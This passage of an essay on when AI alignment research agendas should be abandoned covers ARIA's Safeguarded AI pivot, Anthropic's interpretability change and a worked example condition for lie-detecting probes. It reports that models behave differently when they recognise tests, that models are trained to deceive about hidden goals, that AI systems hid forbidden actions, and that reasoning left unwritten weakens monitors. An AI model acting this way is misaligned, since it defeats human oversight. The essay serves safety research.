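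ARIA could have turned that last question, about how much of the progress would happen anyway, into an abandonment condition by promising to make no award unless a bid was likely to add a stated amount beyond that. Instead, the decision came out of a conversation, which David Dalrymple, the programme's director, describes in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025). Every leading model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected, and METR's measurements showed the same trend. He now thought that general models would soon supply many of the abilities that the grant was meant to develop.

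Dalrymple told two colleagues that he would probably reject every applicant. He had not considered cancelling the competition so close to the deadline until ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive when they called him.

This account fits the experiments on escalation well. The director already doubted the grant but was still following the planned process, and somebody less involved had to point out that he could stop. Little was lost by stopping then, since ARIA had not yet awarded the money, although applicants had been preparing proposals of up to 50 pages. Readers can't check how far the models had exceeded Dalrymple's expectations, because the main text of his thesis contains no dated forecast of what general models would be able to do.

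ARIA stopped the machine learning strand because Dalrymple had come to think it was unnecessary, not because it had failed. A typical abandonment condition would miss this, because most conditions test whether an agenda is failing. An agenda that depends on being ahead of ordinary commercial progress needs a condition about that progress as well as one about its own results.

ARIA then also dropped its plan for the next round of the industrial strand and moved the strand's focus to cybersecurity. The programme's page, *Safeguarded AI*, says that rapid progress had falsified the hypothesis that dangerous dual-use AI might not become openly available. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, replaced him as director.

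In *Safeguarded AI*, the new thesis of May 2026, Ammann explains that the £18 million went to the tools for describing systems and checking proofs. She also reports a bigger change in the programme's aim, which was originally to persuade governments and companies to release powerful AI only through gatekeepers. Ammann now thinks timely international agreement on this is less likely, so the programme will try to make society more resilient, for example by proving that widely used software is secure. ARIA has since given £22 million to eight projects of this kind.

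ARIA kept both theses online and said openly that it had cancelled the strand, so readers can compare the old aims with the new ones. The comparison takes some care because ARIA has reused the cancelled strand's name, Technical Area 2, for the industrial strand. Ammann also lists questions to keep revisiting, such as whether people will still be able to steer leading models through 2030, but sets no threshold for any of them. The programme ends in 2027, when ARIA will have to decide whether the new direction deserves more money.

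It is too early to say whether Dalrymple's forecast was right. Ammann cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line program for analysing biological data, a job that would take a human engineer two to 17 weeks. The result supports Dalrymple's view that general models were improving quickly, but writing software is different from training a controller that can pass a mathematical check. A better test would measure how well general models perform at the end of 2027 on the tasks the £18 million was meant to cover.

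### Anthropic's interpretability team

In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team turned away from reverse-engineering, a year after DeepMind's team did. Its original aim dated back to a 2021 paper by Elhage and colleagues, who hoped to work out a language model's computations in detail, as a programmer might turn a compiled program back into readable source code. They thought this might explain existing safety problems and even help people anticipate problems in models not yet built.

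In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei said Anthropic aimed for interpretability to be able to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. He did not say what share of problems would count as most, or what Anthropic would do if it missed the target.

Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the past year. The team now concentrates on research that could help with safety immediately or within six to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text was going better. Monitors based on such methods already run on Anthropic's products, though the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

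Most of Lindsey's reasons concern new needs rather than the old agenda's results. Researchers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch bad behaviour, but Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems than earlier Claude models without writing its reasoning down. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. AI systems have attacked real computers and tried to hide forbidden actions, so Anthropic needs people who can investigate what a model was "thinking" during such incidents.

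The new methods are meant to provide less than a full explanation. One of them, the Jacobian lens, reads out the concepts that a model represents partway through its computation. The October edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes an improved version that more reliably finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. A tool like this could help catch a model planning something harmful, even if nobody can explain how the model arrived at the plan.

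It isn't clear whether Anthropic has dropped Amodei's target. The target was about detecting problems, which the new work also tries to do, so the team may have changed its method to keep its goal. The target is worded loosely enough that Anthropic could probably claim success with many different results. Less than a month before 2027, Lindsey said that the monitors cannot yet be the main defence, which is a more useful measure of progress than the target.

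### What five cases can show

Casper's forecasts are missing from the table because he was judging an agenda that other people controlled.

| Agenda | What its backers hoped for | Condition set beforehand | What prompted the change | Who decided | What came next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's 2017 research directions | Understandable foundations for advanced AI | None published | Its leaders lost hope | The same leaders | Regrouping, then policy work |
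| OpenAI's Superalignment team | Control of superhuman AI within four years | A target date, but no action if missed | Resignations and a dispute over priorities | Its leaders resigned, and OpenAI broke up the team | Similar work elsewhere |
| Sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind | Latents that match a model's concepts | A task and a baseline, but no stopping score | A lost comparison and other groups' negative results | The research team | Other interpretability work |
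| ARIA's machine learning grant | AI that could write and pass safety proofs | None for ending it | Faster progress in general models | The director, after a colleague's suggestion | Broader tools, then cybersecurity |
| Reverse-engineering at Anthropic | A full account of a model's mechanisms | A loose target for 2027 | Slow progress and urgent safety needs | The interpretability team | Monitoring and investigations |

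None of the five had a complete abandonment condition. If half of all dropped agendas had one, five chosen at random would all lack one only about 3 per cent of the time. These five are not a random sample, but complete conditions are probably still rare.

The cases also show that researchers can give up an agenda without a formal condition, at least when they have other work to go to. We can't tell from these cases how often this happens, because teams get credit for honesty when they announce a change of direction, but teams that kept going when they should have stopped long ago don't announce it. We mostly know about these decisions from the people who made them. They explained their reasons afterwards and may remember the evidence as more decisive than it seemed at the time.

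We also can't tell from five cases without a condition whether one would have helped. MIRI might have stopped sooner, or it might have set a condition that only its leaders could interpret. DeepMind's team might have set a stopping score and then dropped autoencoders because of one easy test, without waiting for the other studies. To find out, researchers would need to follow a group of agendas from the start, some with conditions and some without, and include those that nobody drops.

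## How would one write an abandonment condition for an alignment agenda?

Most teams that dropped agendas worked out what counted as failure only after they were disappointed. To work this out sooner, a team has to choose which part of its plan to test first.

In *Research as a stochastic decision process*, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt (2018) recommends ordering the steps of a project by how much a team learns from each per unit of time. If every step has to work, this usually means starting with the step that has the highest chance of failure per week of work.

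Suppose a project depends on two steps both succeeding, a one-week step with a 50 per cent chance of success and a four-week step with a 90 per cent chance. A team that starts with the short step goes on to the long one only half the time, so it spends 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3 weeks on average. A team that starts with the long step spends 4 + 0.9 × 1 = 4.9 weeks on average. The project has a 45 per cent chance of success either way, but starting with the short step saves almost two weeks on average.

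To find the better order, the team can divide each step's chance of failure by its length and start with the step that has the larger result. The short step gets 0.5 ÷ 1 = 0.5 and the long one gets 0.1 ÷ 4 = 0.025. This assumes that the team discovers a failure only at the end of a step. If the team could discover a failure at any moment, Steinhardt uses the rate ln(1/p) ÷ T, where p is the chance of success and T is the time. That gives 0.69 a week for the short step and 0.026 for the long one, so the short step still goes first.

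The two methods can rank tasks differently. In one of Steinhardt's examples, an easy task takes 30 minutes and has a 90 per cent chance of success, while a hard one takes four hours and has a 40 per cent chance. The first method ranks the easy task higher, and the second ranks the hard one slightly higher. Steinhardt admits that nobody can estimate such numbers well, so he sorts tasks into rough categories instead. He reports that he made little progress for over a year before adopting this approach and finished a project about every four months afterwards, though he had changed other habits too.

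He also advises looking for a quick check on every step before doing any of them in full. A laboratory working on lie detection could collect 50 supposed lies and ask outsiders whether they agree that these are lies before it works for months on a better probe. X's advice to train the monkey first is similar, but Steinhardt's rule also accounts for how long the training takes.

Steinhardt warns against reading too much into one failure, since a team that tries an approach once may have tried only a thousandth of the ways to carry it out. He wants to know why the attempt failed, because the reason may also rule out many similar attempts.

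### Proxy tasks

Another difficulty is that a safety agenda's real goal usually concerns models that don't exist yet. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda and his colleagues recommend choosing a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models that stands in for the goal. They think a proxy is good enough if success on it would convince the researchers that they had made progress.

Their main example is Anthropic's safety testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of bad behaviour in the tests had fallen to zero, apparently because it had become much better at recognising tests. Researchers compared its activations on a prompt about being tested with those on a prompt about ordinary use, and subtracted the difference while the model ran. It then misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time. The long-term goal was to stop future models from acting differently when tested, and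 the proxy was to stop a model that already did so.

Nanda's team also limits open-ended exploration. Researchers follow their curiosity for a period fixed in advance, ideally two weeks, and then look for a proxy task where their insight makes a difference. If they can't find one, they should move on, or take a single extension with its own time limit. The team suggests discussing the decision with someone outside the project.

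This is much looser than pre-registration, because researchers may choose the proxy after they have had the insight and should replace it if it stops tracking the real goal. For example, a lie detector could do very well on a benchmark by spotting models that write "I should lie now" and still miss strategic deception. But in an abandonment condition, the team has to make any change of proxy before it sees the result, because otherwise it could keep changing the proxy and never fail.

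### Do proxies reward quick wins?

Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, replied within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He argues that researchers who fix a problem without knowing why the fix works can't tell when it will stop working. Future models will probably differ a lot from today's, so he prefers knowledge that carries over to them. In a comment on Nanda's post, another critic asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict, before inventing their theories, how those theories would change the world.

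Gao doesn't reject measurement. Researchers in his field can test a proposed circuit, a small part of a network thought to produce some behaviour, by disabling the rest of the network and checking whether the behaviour remains. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behaviour with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. Gao's team has explained behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, although in models it had trained to be easy to understand.

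Gao says that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures of understanding. A condition based on those measures would end the agenda at once, so its backers would need a weaker one. He thinks researchers could eventually produce a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's small language model from 2018. That would be a reasonable milestone if it had a deadline and a test of whether the interpretation is faithful to the model.

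Nanda's team accepts that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs and wants part of the field to pursue it. But the team thinks researchers more often persist too long than stop too soon. It describes the two-week limit as a check-in, after which researchers can try another approach to the same problem.

One of the examples from Nanda's team shows how a strict time limit could end a project too early. A project under Jack Lindsey at Anthropic began with the question of what a model's "assistant" character is, and had no clear goal for a month or two. The researchers then found a direction in the model's activations that seemed to correspond to this character, and tested whether strengthening it made the model harder to misuse. Two weeks and one two-week extension might not have been enough. Nanda's team thinks Lindsey could relax the rule because his group had unusually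 good research taste and early access to new models.

Evidence from other sciences supports exploration but doesn't show how long it should last. *Exploit or Explore?*, a study of how scientific laboratories allocate their resources, estimates that without exploration the laboratories would have produced substantially less work and received far fewer citations. A laboratory can explore by giving one idea a long time or by giving many ideas two weeks each. Short time limits suit questions that a quick experiment can answer, and Nanda's team agrees that work on new model designs needs more time.

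### Can conditions train research taste?

A researcher who attaches a probability to each condition can later check how accurate those probabilities were. In 2022 Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, reported a similar check on more than 700 predictions its staff had made about their own grants. The probabilities roughly matched how often the outcomes happened, except for some overconfidence near certainty. But the average squared error was about 0.22, where a perfect forecaster would score 0 and someone who always said 50 per cent would score 0.25.

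The staff therefore judged their own uncertainty fairly well, but were only slightly good at picking out which outcomes would happen. The report did not show that scoring improved their predictions. Research agendas also take longer to resolve than most grant milestones. And because researchers affect their own results, they can improve their record by predicting results that are easy to achieve.

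Having too few predictions is a bigger obstacle. Suppose a researcher gives each of ten agendas a 70 per cent chance of meeting its conditions, when the true chance is 50 per cent. There is still a 17 per cent chance that at least seven will succeed, in which case the researcher will see no sign of overconfidence. With 50 predictions, the chance of at least 35 successes, the number the researcher expects, falls to about 0.3 per cent. Few people see ten agendas through in a career, but a team that makes a prediction before every two-week check-in could reach 50 in about two years.

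The team would need to state its confidence in each prediction as a number. Anthropic had "moderate confidence" in the red-teaming goal that it met early, and nobody can score a phrase like that for accuracy. Even a perfect forecaster could have poor research taste, since someone who works only on dull questions may predict the answers very well. The predictions would be more useful for judging taste if researchers also made them about projects they had turned down and other people took up.

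### A complete condition

A complete version of the laboratory's invented promise about probes, which required one to catch 90 per cent of lies by the end of 2028, might look like this:

| Part | What the laboratory writes |
|---|---|
| Claim | A probe can tell when a model denies having a goal that it believes it has. The claim does not cover misleading statements that are true. |
| Observation | The judges test probes on 1,000 false denials and 1,000 honest ones, from at least ten models trained to have hidden goals. Each model must also act on its goal in tasks unlike those in its training. |
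| Threshold | The best probe catches at least 95 per cent of the false denials and flags no more than 1 per cent of the honest ones. |
| Dates | The judges approve a test set by the end of 2027 and report the result by the end of 2028. If fewer than four groups have made serious and different attempts, they wait one more year, once. |
| Judge | The funder appoints three outsiders who have no stake in probes. They keep the test set private. |
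| Action | Funding for probes ends in March 2029 unless the judges certify a pass. The staff get a year's support to start other work, and two people continue until the end of 2030. |
| Changes | The judges may approve changes until June 2028. They publish both versions and report the result under each. |

The first date is for the test set, which is the hard part. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) examined seven families of models that researchers had trained to deceive, and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. There is more evidence of belief in the paper's own models. One, trained to believe that its user is female, uses feminine forms when it translates the user's words into French, but says it doesn't know the user's gender when asked. Memorising a false answer would not explain the feminine forms.

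The first version's threshold of 90 per cent was arbitrary, so the new one is higher. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope that lie detectors will be one useful tool among many from a strong hope that they can make us, for example, 95 per cent sure that a model doesn't believe it has a certain goal. Suppose half of 1,000 models have a hidden goal and all of them deny it. A probe that catches 90 per cent of the lies misses 50 liars and clears 495 of the 500 honest models, so 9.2 per cent of the models it clears are lying. If it catches 95 per cent, it misses 25 liars and the share falls to 4.8 per cent, just under the 5 per cent that the strong hope allows.

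The limit on false alarms matters just as much, because a condition that left it out would let the laboratory later choose the limit that makes its results look better. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a test of deception by AI agents under pressure, a probe ranked deceptive behaviour above honest behaviour 97.9 per cent of the time. It caught 56.8 per cent of the deceptive cases with false alarms at 2 per cent, but only 18.9 per cent with false alarms at 1 per cent.

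The judges would also need to check how the laboratory set its probe's cutoff. Cooney and colleagues repeated a study that had reported catching at least 96 per cent of lies with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, and found a fault in the code that set the cutoff. After they corrected it, the detection rate was 73.2 per cent.

Probes could pass or fail this condition. On Cooney's models, the probes and a similar detector scored between 0.50 and 0.65 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. Hollinsworth and colleagues later had two models deny having a hidden goal that only one of them had. Their probe caught 94 per cent of the lies with 3 per cent false alarms, which is close to the threshold, but this result is for a single pair of models.

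### The baseline improves

Suppose a developer releases a much better text monitor in early 2028. The monitor is a second AI model that reads everything the developer's main model writes. It catches 97 per cent of the lies on a public test, while the best probe catches 96. The probe is on course to pass, but developers may no longer need it. ARIA had the same problem when general models overtook its machine learning grant.

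Probes have only a small lead over text monitors. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared the two on two tests of sabotage by AI agents. The best probes ranked sabotage above honest work 98.7 and 98.0 per cent of the time. The best monitors, which could not see the agents' written reasoning, did so 97.7 and 97.6 per cent of the time.

It would be too strict to require the probe to beat the monitor, because the two may be useful together. Out of 1,000 lies, this monitor misses 30. If the probe's mistakes are unrelated to the monitor's, it will catch about 29 of those 30, but if both fail on the same subtle lies, it may catch none. The laboratory should therefore add:

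> The best probe must also catch at least half of the lies that the best text monitor misses. The judges choose the monitor shortly before the test and let it read the model's written reasoning. Together, the probe and monitor may flag no more than 1 per cent of honest denials.

The original threshold should stay, because the baseline can also get worse. Lindsey expects text monitors to miss more as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. A probe could then beat a failing monitor without having improved.

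The laboratory might reply that probes are worth having even if they add nothing, because they take far less compute to run. That may be true, but it is a separate claim and needs its own condition. The laboratory can easily defend the new clause as an honest revision, because it adds the clause before the deadline for changes and the clause makes the test harder to pass.

### A new generation makes the test obsolete

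Later in the spring of 2028, new models appear that do most of their reasoning without writing it down. The judges' test set uses models from 2026, so a probe could pass on those and fail on the new ones. The judges can't easily build a new test, because they confirmed what the old models believed partly by reading their written reasoning, as Cooney and colleagues did.

The backers could reasonably ask for more time, but building a new test might take a year, and another generation of models could be out by then. For example, more powerful models came out before Anthropic's laboratory trial on biological weapons ended.

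A new generation might also help the probes. Across 31 models of different sizes, all four of the detectors that Cooney and colleagues tried tended to work better on more capable models. But those models were lying because a prompt told them to, and the detectors that read activations did much worse on models trained to lie. The judges would have to run the test to find out, so the laboratory should add:

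> The judges use the most capable model with public weights that is at least six months old in June 2028, and also run the old test for comparison. If they cannot establish what the new model believes, they report "no valid test". Funding for probes then ends, but the laboratory may spend a quarter of that funding for one year on building a test.

Under this clause, the agenda no longer continues by default when its test becomes obsolete. The money goes to the problem holding the agenda back, and the laboratory can't spend it on better probes that nobody can evaluate. The judges use models with public weights because outsiders can't read other models' activations, so even a pass would leave some doubt about the most advanced models.

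### The team narrowly misses

In December 2028 the judges report that the best probe caught 94.2 per cent of the 1,000 lies. The backers point out that a probe with a true rate of exactly 95 per cent would do this badly about 14 per cent of the time. They also note that it would have passed if the false alarm limit had been 1.5 per cent. Even a small change in that limit could matter a lot, since the probe in *AgentDecept* caught three times as many cases when its limit rose from 1 to 2 per cent.

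The agenda has failed its condition, and the main funding should end. Bad luck is a poor excuse because luck could equally have helped, and the backers would not have asked for a second test if the probe had caught 951. The deadline for changes has also passed. The judges make the decision because most of the students in Liang's experiments voted to continue after a miss like this.

Still, it seems wasteful for eight lies in 1,000 to decide the future of a whole agenda, and stakes that high give everyone a reason to argue about the labels. The laboratory can use a graded action in its next condition:

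> Funding falls by 10 per cent for each percentage point by which the best probe's catch rate is below 95 per cent, and ends if that rate is 85 per cent or less. Funding also ends if the best probe falls short of 95 per cent twice in a row.

Under this version, the laboratory would lose 8 per cent of its budget if the score were 94.2 per cent. The backers would therefore have less to gain from disputing a few labels. The last sentence prevents the agenda from continuing indefinitely by narrowly missing its target. The laboratory can't apply the new version to the 2028 result, but the two people who continue until 2030 could use it if their work leads to a new proposal.

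### Agendas without experiments

Theorists who want to define deception mathematically, or to prove that a kind of AI system would be safe, may have nothing to test for years. MIRI's leaders had little to judge their progress by except how hopeful they felt. But theorists can be wrong in ways that other people can check, and Steinhardt suggests starting with counterexamples. If an argument would work equally well in a case where its conclusion is false, the argument is flawed.

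The two models that denied the same goal are a counterexample of this kind. Both gave the same answer, but only one was lying. Any definition of lying that depends only on a model's written answer must treat the two alike, so the pair rules out all such definitions. A group working on such definitions could have committed to dropping them if anyone found a pair like this, and could have offered a prize for one.

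Theorists can also commit to solving a simplified version of their problem by a set date. For example, a group trying to define lying might promise that by the end of 2028 its definition will separate lies from honest mistakes in 30 written cases chosen by outsiders. It might also promise to prove, by the same date, at least one result that doesn't simply restate the definition. If the group misses either goal, it could narrow the agenda to the cases it can handle, or publish a description of the obstacle and stop.

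A simplified problem can mislead if it leaves out what makes the real one hard, so the group should ask a critic to choose the problem, as opponents help design the test in an adversarial collaboration. The group could also require that someone outside it use its work to prove or build something by a certain date. MIRI's private research could not have met that condition, and a group that wanted to keep its work secret would need to let a few outsiders read it.

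Some theories are too new even for this. Their backers can still agree to stop hiring after two years unless an outside reader can explain what the group has learned. The reader might be wrong, but the backers would at least have to persuade someone whose job doesn't depend on the agenda.
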